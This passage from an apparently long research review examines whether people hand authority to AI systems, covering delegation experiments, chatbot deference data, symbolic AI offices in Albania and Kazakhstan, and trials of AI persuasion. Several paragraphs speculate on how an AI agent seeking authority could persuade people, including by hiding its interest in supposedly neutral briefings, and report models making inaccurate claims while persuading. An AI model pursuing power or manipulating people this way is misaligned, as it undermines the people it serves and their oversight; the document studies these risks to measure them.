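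The penalty may also depend on people knowing which player is the AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had three people and a computer player contribute to a common pot for ten rounds, with the computer labelled as either a human or an AI. How much people contributed depended on the group's contributions, not on the label. Players saw only the group's combined contributions, so they could not single out the AI. If that is what removed the penalty, people who delegate have a reason to hide the delegation, as the chip traders were able to.

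### How often chatbot users hand over their own judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. The conversations came from one week in December 2025, and Claude models graded them for severity. In one category relevant to handover, users let the AI judge what is right and wrong for them. In another, they let it make personal decisions or write messages that they send word for word. Severe cases of each made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases of each kind.

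Milder cases were more common. The rate of moderate or severe cases, including conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. Users had mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and they seldom objected. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe cases received more approval than average. Such cases also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

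Some people evidently like being told what to do and ask for it without being deceived. A few regretted it afterwards, such as users who sent a message the AI had drafted and then felt that it "wasn't me". However, Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, not people, so the figures could reflect a few heavy users or occasional lapses by many. All of these users were also free to ignore the advice, so they were deferring to an adviser. This shows that a chatbot can gain authority without anyone formally granting it, but it doesn't show that the same people would vote for one.

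### What separates these settings from public office

| Study | What people could hand over | For how long | How they could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One move in a trading game | One turn | Play the next turn themselves |
| Biswas and colleagues | One answer | One item | Answer the next item themselves |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | All their payments into a pot | Ten rounds | No way until the game ended |
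| Sharma and colleagues | Personal judgements and messages | As long as they kept asking | Stop asking |

The stakes in the laboratory were tiny. The chip traders earned an average bonus of $4.50, while a 4% saving on the city's contracts would be worth $12 million a year. Larger gains should make delegation more attractive, and Wheeler and colleagues found that people who expected to save money wanted to automate more. Larger potential losses should make people more careful, but officials may also want to avoid blame for them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite experiments in which people used human delegates to deflect blame for selfish choices. An official who could blame an AI agent for an unpopular contract might be more willing to delegate than the players in these games were.

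People would probably hand over more power if they had more time. Most of these experiments ended within a single session, which leaves little time for people who trust an AI with one task to start trusting it with others, or for a purchasing office to lose its staff. An experiment can therefore show that people refuse a sudden transfer of power but fail to detect a gradual one.

People are more reluctant to delegate to an AI when they notice that they can't undo the result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks. Sending an email to a professor, which the students could not undo, got the lowest trust rating (3.1 out of 5) and the strongest wish for the agent to ask first (4.65). Students disliked the agent acting without a preview even when they rated the result a success. The sample is very small,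 but if an email provokes this much caution, irrevocably giving an agent control of a city's budget should provoke much more.

Finally, the players delegated only for themselves, while a council decides for everyone. Majority voting tends to amplify the members' existing leaning. Of the chip traders, 19% preferred the Delegate. If each of nine councillors independently had the same chance of favouring full delegation, a majority would vote for it less than 2% of the time. Real councillors influence one another, so a few respected supporters could raise that figure considerably.

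### The missing experiment

None of these studies had groups vote, with money at stake, on whether to give an AI the final say irrevocably. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Groups of five could manage a real fund of £100 for 20 rounds, deciding each round how to invest it and share the returns. For the first five rounds, they would decide by majority while an AI made recommendations, so that they could judge its record. They would then vote in private on whether the AI should make all the remaining decisions.

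Half the groups would be able to dismiss the AI at any time by a later majority vote, while the rest would have to keep it until the fund had paid out. To measure how much people value the right to dismiss the AI, the researchers could offer to add 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% to the returns under AI management and have everyone vote on each offer. A computer would then pick one of the four votes at random and carry out the result, which gives people a reason to take each vote seriously. If most groups accepted a dismissible AI for an extra 10% but a permanent one only for an extra 50%, that would show that they place a high value on being able to dismiss it.

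As with the survey question, one version should put a human in the AI's place. In another, the AI would argue its own case before the vote. The researchers could also have the AI start dividing the returns unfairly in round 15 and count how many of the groups that could dismiss it did so. Detecting a difference between 30% and 50% of groups voting yes would take about 93 groups for each version. Two versions would need about 930 people, fewer than half as many as Godazgar and colleagues analysed.

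A yes vote would still be weak evidence that a city would give an AI permanent authority, since the authority in the experiment would end the same afternoon and nobody could lose more than a share of £100. If groups refused despite the low stakes and a 50% bonus, that would be much stronger evidence that people do not easily hand over irrevocable power.

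## Examining offices and board seats already given to AI systems

Since 2018, politicians and companies have announced AI candidates, an AI minister, an AI party leader and AI board members. None of the best-known cases clearly moved control of an important decision from people to an AI. Unlike the experiments in the last section, these cases involve real offices, at least in name, and they show how much power leaders give away when they can choose the terms themselves.

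Checking a case means asking what the AI could decide, who signed on its behalf, who could remove it and what happened next. The first question is the hardest to answer, because announcements usually give the AI's title and mission but don't list the decisions it can make. It helps to look for a person who lost the power to decide something when the AI was appointed.

### Candidates in elections

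| Election | AI | Who would have held the office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | An unnamed system | Michihito Matsuda | 4,013 votes, third place |
| President of Russia, 2018 | Alice | Nobody | Not on the ballot |
| UK parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | AI Steve | Steve Endacott | 179 votes |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | VIC | Victor Miller | 327 votes in the primary |

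Matsuda, a human candidate for mayor, put a robot's face on the campaign posters and promised to use AI in running the city. An opinion article by TRT World wrongly describes Matsuda as a machine. The article also credits Alice, a voice assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, with a couple of thousand votes. The presidential ballot that year listed eight people and no AI, so Russians did not cast those votes in the election.

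In Britain and Wyoming, too, the winner would have been a human who had promised to follow an AI. Endacott would have taken the seat in parliament and voted as constituents directed through the chatbot. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person can stand for office, and the ballot carried Miller's own name. Either candidate could have broken the promise once elected. VIC ran on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI cut off Miller's access during the race because it bans the use of its tools for campaigning. A mayor who relied on VIC would therefore have been subject to OpenAI's terms of use.

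Endacott won 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total, although 31% of Britons surveyed by IE University three years earlier favoured giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. The comparison is a little unfair, since unknown independents rarely do well whatever they propose. Still, this was the one British attempt to turn that support into votes, and the result is a reason not to treat the survey figure as a forecast.

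### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella, which had been an assistant on the government's public services website since January. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that Rama promised Diella would manage and award all public tenders. According to Tirana Times, the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for the system, so he could presumably remove it. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Diella addressed parliament during Rama's speaking time.

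More than a year later, Diella does not award tenders. In March 2026, Rama set 2027 as the date for having AI in procurement, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). Diella had been the minister for tenders for months before anyone started building the software for the job. In remarks published by May in Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had approved them and that building the system could now begin.

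Diella has meanwhile continued to help citizens with paperwork. The government counted 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal, according to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. By November 2026 the totals had passed 3 million interactions and reached 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. This is useful work at the executor level. Diella helps issue documents under rules that people wrote, and it would do the same without the title of minister.

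The plans for procurement have also become more modest. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* lists risk analysis, preparing documents and keeping a virtual file on each business so that firms don't have to gather papers for every bid. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes a promise that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. If that happens, the AI's role will be advisory and clerical. It could still gain real authority if officials approve its risk scores without reading them, so the first year of operation will matter more than the announcements so far.

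Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concern Diella. The court rejected the request in October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) explains that the court did not consider the provisions open to this kind of review and found that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. Two judges would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

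The court ruled in favor of Rama's government because it found that Diella was not a minister. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court called Diella a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that nothing in the decrees made it a member of the cabinet. The court also held that the official to whom the law gives a power stays responsible for how it is used, with or without AI. The government's website nevertheless presented Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

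In Albania, some authority over tenders moved from one group of people to another, not to an AI system. Rama told Albeu that ministries and ministers no longer have anything to do with tenders, because a central purchasing body now runs them. That body gains real authority, as do the people who will choose the data and criteria for its software.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. As of August 2026 the investigation was still open, nobody had been indicted, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's own development. But the case weakens Rama's main argument for an AI minister, that it cannot take a bribe, because the people who configure it can.

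### Party leaders and a joke about the presidency

Japan's Path to Rebirth party announced in September 2025 that an AI would become its leader. The party had won no seats in that summer's elections to the Tokyo assembly and the upper house, and its founder had stepped down. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who researches AI, became the human leader. He said the AI would not dictate members' political activities but would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among them. That could be a genuine delegation, but it covers a small budget in a party with very little power, and Okumura and the members could end it at any time.

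The South Korean proposals of October 2026 to make AI president had even less substance. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Один чат-бот, два ответа* (2026) ran under a line saying that South Koreans had proposed this, but the article shows that opposition politicians were mocking President Lee Jae Myung. Lee had posted an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini to defend having the heads of two investigative agencies at cabinet meetings. At a party leadership meeting the next day, Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party played a recording in which he asked Gemini whether it should be president instead. Gemini replied that elected politicians must run the country. The party's leader then named Kim and Gemini the best leadership members of the day.

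The dispute behind the joke is more relevant to delegation. Lee's office said the president had used Gemini to check legal facts and had not asked it how to govern. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (The Korea Times, 2026) supports this account. It reports that Lee had been calling for the agency heads to attend since January, so Gemini supplied an argument for a decision he had already made.

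Gemini also supplied arguments to Lee's opponents. OhmyNews' *대통령이 썼다고 비난하더니… 국힘 최고위 등장한 '제미나이'* reports that Kim first asked whether the attendance could damage trust in investigations, and Gemini answered that it was legally permissible but called for caution. Kim then added that Lee was a defendant in criminal trials, and the next answer was much more critical. When an adviser's answers depend this much on how a question is worded, whoever words it keeps most of the power. A council that wants independent advice should publish its prompts along with the answers, and ideally let its opponents write a second set of prompts.

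### A vote on the board of a sovereign wealth fund

Kazakhstan has the strongest formal case. Samruk-Kazyna is a state fund that managed about $88 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. In October 2025 it made its AI system, SKAI, an independent voting member of its board of directors. According to a fund executive in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), SKAI had taken part in six meetings by early January, with three to seven items each. That means it had voted on between 18 and 42 items. The executive said SKAI wrote an opinion on each item and voted in favour of nearly all of them, as did the other directors.

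A single vote changes the result only when the other members are evenly split. Suppose a board has eight people and one AI. If each person is as likely to vote for a proposal as against it, they split four to four 27% of the time, and the AI then decides. If each person votes in favour 95% of the time, they split evenly about once in 2,800 votes. On a board that nearly always agrees, a single vote gives its holder almost no power.

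SKAI's vote may not have been valid either. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator told an association of minority shareholders, in reply to its question, that only a natural person can be a director, even at state-owned companies. By then the fund had formally notified the stock exchange of the appointment, and its website still listed SKAI among its top managers.

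SKAI's written opinions could matter more than its vote if the other directors relied on them. Counting the proposals that the board changed or rejected after SKAI objected would help show whether they did. There can't have been many by January, since SKAI had seldom voted against anything. A bigger change may come lower down in the organisation. In Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*, the fund's then chief executive said that within two years managers would make 70% of their decisions with AI taking part. "Taking part" could mean anything from a spreadsheet forecast to a recommendation that nobody questions, so the figure does not show that AI would hold 70% of the authority.

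If anyone gained from SKAI's seat, it was probably the government, which owns the fund. An independent director is supposed to be independent of the owner, but BAQ.KZ reports that the language model behind SKAI belongs to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. There is no evidence that the ministry influenced any vote, though SKAI would have been easier to influence than a person with a reputation to protect.

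Events in late 2026 left little doubt that the government controls the fund. In November the anti-corruption service detained the chief executive on suspicion of corruption-related crimes, and on 1 December the government appointed a successor by its own resolution, as reported in Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). According to Aq Zhaiyq's *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»*, President Tokayev criticised the fund for imitating reforms, among other things. The fund had said that SKAI would make its management more transparent. The arrests do not prove that SKAI failed at this, since the suspected deals may never have come before the board, but they do show that knowing who sits on a company's board tells us little about the rest of the company.

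Other companies have been more cautious or have only discussed giving an AI such a role. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi added an AI called Aiden Insight to its board in 2024 as an observer without a vote. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive, but his remark gave no system any authority. OpenAI's board would have to make the appointment and could presumably reverse it, just as it reversed its dismissal of Altman in 2023. SKAI is therefore the only one of these systems that cast votes, and nothing suggests that any of its votes was both lawful and decisive.

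### Advice to voters and politicians

An AI can also influence who holds office without holding one. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes a test that Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki ran during the last week of Japan's lower house election in February 2026. They invented 36,300 voters who differed in gender, region and views on 12 issues, such as nuclear power and the consumption tax. They then asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, which party each voter should support.

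Changing a voter's policy views changed how often a model recommended a party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing the voter's gender or region changed it by only 0.5 to 7 points. A good adviser should respond mainly to policy views, as the models did. But when those views were left-leaning, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held broadly similar positions. When the profile contained no policy views, three of the five often recommended the Liberal Democratic Party and four rarely recommended the Communists, so the models had no general lean to the left.

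Hall and Miyazaki attributed the result to which sites the models could access. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website, while Japan's main news organisations block AI companies' software from their pages for copyright reasons. The models cited the party's sites heavily and treated them as news. If this explanation is right, an open website and news organisations' copyright policies gave a party an advantage, even if no one intended it. A voter who asked a second chatbot would probably have got the same answer, because all five models lacked access to the same news sites.

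The experiment measured the models' advice and included no real voters. The effect on an election depends on what share of voters ask for advice, what share of those hold the relevant views, and what share of that group change their vote. If those shares were, hypothetically, 10%, 30% and 5%, the models would change 0.15% of votes, enough to matter only in a close race. Voters would also keep their formal authority, as would any politician who asks a chatbot for advice.

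Politicians do consult AI systems, and outsiders seldom learn how much the answers influence them. Before taking office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on aides for research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that President Trump confirmed using AI but would not say how, and that Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare. It also reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff accidentally left text from Claude in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill. Their use of AI came to light only through that mistake, which suggests that much similar use goes unnoticed.

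### Real authority and publicity

Excluding the advisory cases, there are ten cases. The four election campaigns, the joke in Seoul and Altman's prediction gave no power to an AI. The other four were actual appointments, but Aiden Insight had no vote, Path to Rebirth had no seats, Diella had no tenders to award, and SKAI voted with a near-unanimous board. On this evidence, none of the ten gave an AI real authority over an important public or economic decision, although SKAI's opinions and Path to Rebirth's resource decisions could have involved a little.

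The sponsors benefited more from these appointments. Rama got worldwide attention for a fight against corruption while purchasing moved to a central body, and Samruk-Kazyna could call itself the first in Central Asia to have a voting AI director. Little-known candidates got press coverage they could not have bought. None of them had to give up a power in return, which is probably why these offices were so easy to create. The cases are therefore good evidence that leaders will give an AI a title, but not that they will give it anything they want to keep.

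These four appointments don't show that handovers are rare. Even if they were a random sample, finding no real transfer among them would be consistent with a true rate as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. They are also far from random, because journalists write about an avatar in traditional dress and not about software that scores bids in a purchasing office. To someone assessing a particular city or company, the AI's title should matter less than which payments it can send, which contracts it can sign, and which of its recommendations people now accept without reading.

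## Measuring how strongly AI persuades

A text conversation of about 15 minutes with a leading AI model shifts people's stated opinion of a policy by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, more than elite debaters manage. Most of that shift disappears within ten months. The trials behind these figures covered policies, petitions, charities and election candidates. None tested whether people could be persuaded to give an AI authority, so applying the results to a handover of power is extrapolation.

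### How a persuasion trial works

Researchers first ask people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as that a city should let an AI agent award its contracts. They then randomly assign each person to talk with either an AI that tries to persuade them or a chatbot that discusses a neutral topic, such as travel. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the first group averages 55 and the second averages 42, the effect is 13 points.

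Random assignment ensures that the groups differ at the start only by chance. The neutral chat controls for the possibility that answering a question twice, or spending ten minutes with a chatbot, might change people's answers whatever the topic. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers see how people who initially disagreed reacted.

Trials are easy to compare wrongly because some researchers report the average movement along the scale and others report the change in the share of people who agree, and both can be written as "13 points". If 100 people all move from 45 to 58, the average rises by 13 points and the share above 50 rises from zero to 100%. If they all move from 20 to 33, the average rises by the same amount but the share above 50 stays at zero. A trial without a neutral group shows how much people changed, but not how much of that change the persuader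 caused.

### AI against expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy proposals. The researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to argue with facts and evidence. All the human persuaders except the untrained laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

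| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

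The debaters had the best chance of beating the AI. Each had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four were world champions, and as a group they chose which proposals everyone would argue about. The coaching tool then let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

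The last two rows of the table make coaching look even less useful than it was. The 4.6 is a pooled estimate from several experiments, while the 4.1 compares the coached debaters only with the AI models in their own experiment. Measured the second way, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best, a coached debater, reached only 9.9 points, compared with an AI average of 13.9. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different human groups.

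The setting suited the AI, though. Everyone communicated by text, and the human persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. They could not paste in prepared answers or start typing until their partner had replied. The canvassers presumably do most of their work face to face, and a trusted colleague talking to a councillor over lunch would have advantages that nobody in these experiments had.

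### Information, speed and accuracy

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about the same message length and speed. The debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message, while the AI without these limits sent 294 words in under a second. When the AI was held to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

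The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. So the AI is probably more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information than a person can type. However, the experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. People also enjoyed the restricted conversations less.

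The number of claims a persuader makes seems to matter more than their accuracy, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Earlier trials had pointed to a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science that December, reports on 76,977 British adults who each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. But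 when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining every feature that helped would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all the conversations.

Lying does not seem to be what makes AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?*, from the British government body that helped to run the trials, suggests that a model which keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker ones. A council that receives a long and convincing case from an AI should therefore have somebody check the claims, because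 the council's impression of the AI's honesty is a poor guide to their accuracy.

However, telling a model to use information does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people, using two American issues, a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second of its two experiments, the instruction to use information raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. (These are changes in the share of people on the persuader's side, so they are not comparable with the 13 points above.) The size of the shift had no clear relation to how prominently a conversation featured named sources and numbers, but shifts were larger when the model urged people to do something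 specific, such as calling a representative.

The two sets of findings may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims. Their ratings also show only which features correlated with persuasion. Still, researchers should test each AI agent whose persuasiveness they want to know, since the same instruction can make one model more persuasive and another less.

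### Adverts, candidates and warning labels

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a real campaign video, which raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with AI raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the AI effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier study. The videos lasted no more than a minute, while a typical AI conversation ran seven turns, so some of the AI's advantage may come from having more time. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model overall (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the least (11.8), with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between.

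Views of well-known politicians are harder to shift. In a trial published in Nature in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. That was still about four times the average effect of the political adverts that researchers had tested in earlier elections. The Spokesman-Review reports that about one in ten voters in Canada and Poland switched to the candidate the AI promoted, as did one in 25 in the United States. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

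Telling people they are talking to an AI does not seem to protect them from persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot but different information about it. Without a label, people moved 12.6 points towards its position. With a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, as European Union rules on transparency might suggest, they moved 13.1 points. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, and moved only 6.3 points.

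The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, realised they had been talking to an AI, but they did not know what it was trying to achieve. All three groups talked to the persuasive chatbot, so the 12.6 points are a before-and-after change and may include some movement that would have happened anyway. The difference of nearly seven points between the groups is the reliable result.

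That trial, from July 2026, also showed no sign that AI persuasion is improving as rapidly as AI's abilities in mathematics or programming. It used a GPT-5.6 model and only issues on which earlier models had been quite persuasive, but people moved about as far as they had with GPT-4o more than a year before (11.8 points). However, one comparison between different trials cannot establish a ceiling on persuasion.

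### From changed minds to action

To hand over power, people have to do something, such as vote, sign or pay. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether AI can persuade people to act in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), using real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people who talked to the persuasive AI also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus.

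Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The first experiment compared 15 versions of the conversation, using different models and instructions, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

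This null result is weak evidence against a correlation, because with only 15 versions to compare, the true correlation could still be about 0.5. With eight versions, the uncertainty is even greater. The researchers also compared versions of the conversation rather than individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

The results for the separate strategies are better evidence that opinion and action respond to different things. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act.

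The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did, so it was mostly getting sympathisers to act rather than turning opponents into activists. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result fits what political scientists have long known about the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. An AI agent seeking authority might therefore do better by mobilising its few existing supporters than by converting everyone else.

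In the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, talked with a professional canvasser, or had a neutral chat, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, while people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. More of them donated, and those who did gave larger amounts.

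All of these actions were low-stakes. Signing a petition takes a few moments and leads to some unwanted emails, and the donors were giving away a small bonus that the researchers had just given them. The results show that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say, but they are a poor guide to decisions that could put someone's job or savings at risk.

### Fading effects and scarce attention

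In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their contests between AI and human experts, five to ten months after the original conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, talking to an AI had initially moved ratings by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. When the researchers offered the donation group a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people gave.

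The earlier trials, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The follow-ups suggest that a single conversation loses more than half its effect within weeks and most of the rest within a year. Fading would matter less if people made a permanent decision straight after the conversation. It might also matter less if they talked to the same AI every day, because repetition could renew the effect, though people could also grow tired of the AI. *Talk2AI* (2026) recorded 770 Italian adults talking to AI models in four separate rounds, which is the kind of data needed to test whether repetition renews the effect.

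Before most of these results appeared, Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that fears about AI and elections were overblown. They pointed out that political persuasion usually achieves very little. One review of 40 field experiments, for example, put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. They also argued that attention is scarce, and that participants in AI trials had been paid to listen. They added that AI was not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages and might work best when the evidence was on its side.

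Later evidence has weakened the last two points. AI models have since been more persuasive than campaign videos, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and inaccurate claims appear to persuade about as well as accurate ones. The argument that political persuasion is weak has held up much better, because an effect that shrinks from 12.9 points to 1.9 is close to what a sceptic would have predicted. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon responded to the 2025 trials by repeating that people might not engage with AI the same way outside a paid experiment. Nothing published since has settled whether they would.

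Some evidence goes against the objection about attention. In the 2025 trials, people could stop after two turns without losing pay, but they continued for seven on average. More importantly, an assistant that people already use doesn't have to find an audience, as a campaign does. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six popular models that had no instructions to persuade anyone. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. The trial shows that a model can influence people who only wanted to discuss something, but because these people were paid too, it doesn't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary life.

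Real political arguments also have another side, but none of the trials that measured an AI's persuasive effect had an opponent reply to it before people gave their final rating. An equally good opponent, perhaps using the same model, might cancel out much of the effect. *DeliberationBench* offers an indirect comparison, because its proposals came from earlier events where citizens had discussed them in groups and questioned competing experts. The AI conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as those events had, but only the events brought Democrats and Republicans closer together.

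### Testing persuasion about AI authority

Of these trials, *DeliberationBench* came closest to the subject of handovers, because 34 of its 65 proposals were about how AI chatbots should behave, such as which sources they should cite and whether they may give offensive answers. People's views moved by an average of 1.30 points on a 0–10 scale on these proposals and by 0.94 on ordinary political ones. These averages count movement in either direction, so they don't measure persuasive effects, but they suggest that people's opinions about AI are less settled than their opinions about taxes or energy.

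Two other studies measured opinions about AI in public life. In *Shaping Opinion* (2026), people watched AI models debate, and as many participants moved towards supporting strict limits on AI as moved away from supporting them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a strong warning that the chatbot was politically biased made people about a quarter of a standard deviation less willing to let politicians use AI even to gather information on policy. Persuasion can therefore reduce support for AI in government as well as increase it.

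An AI could be more or less persuasive about its own authority than about other subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew little about the issue, and few people know much about AI procurement agents. But an agent that asks for power reveals its aim, and knowing the persuader's aim roughly halved the shift in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial. So 6 points is a better starting guess than 13 for an agent that argues openly for its own appointment, while 13 is safer for one that hides its interest, perhaps by writing supposedly neutral briefing papers.

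A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could ask people how strongly they support a plan to let an AI agent award all the city's contracts. One group would have a neutral chat, another would talk to an AI that argues for the plan, and a third would talk to the same AI and then to an opponent of the plan for the same amount of time. A fourth group would hear a human expert argue for it. Everyone would rate the plan again that day and a month later. Half of each group should rate a permanent version of the plan and half a revocable one, because an AI might win support only for the revocable version.

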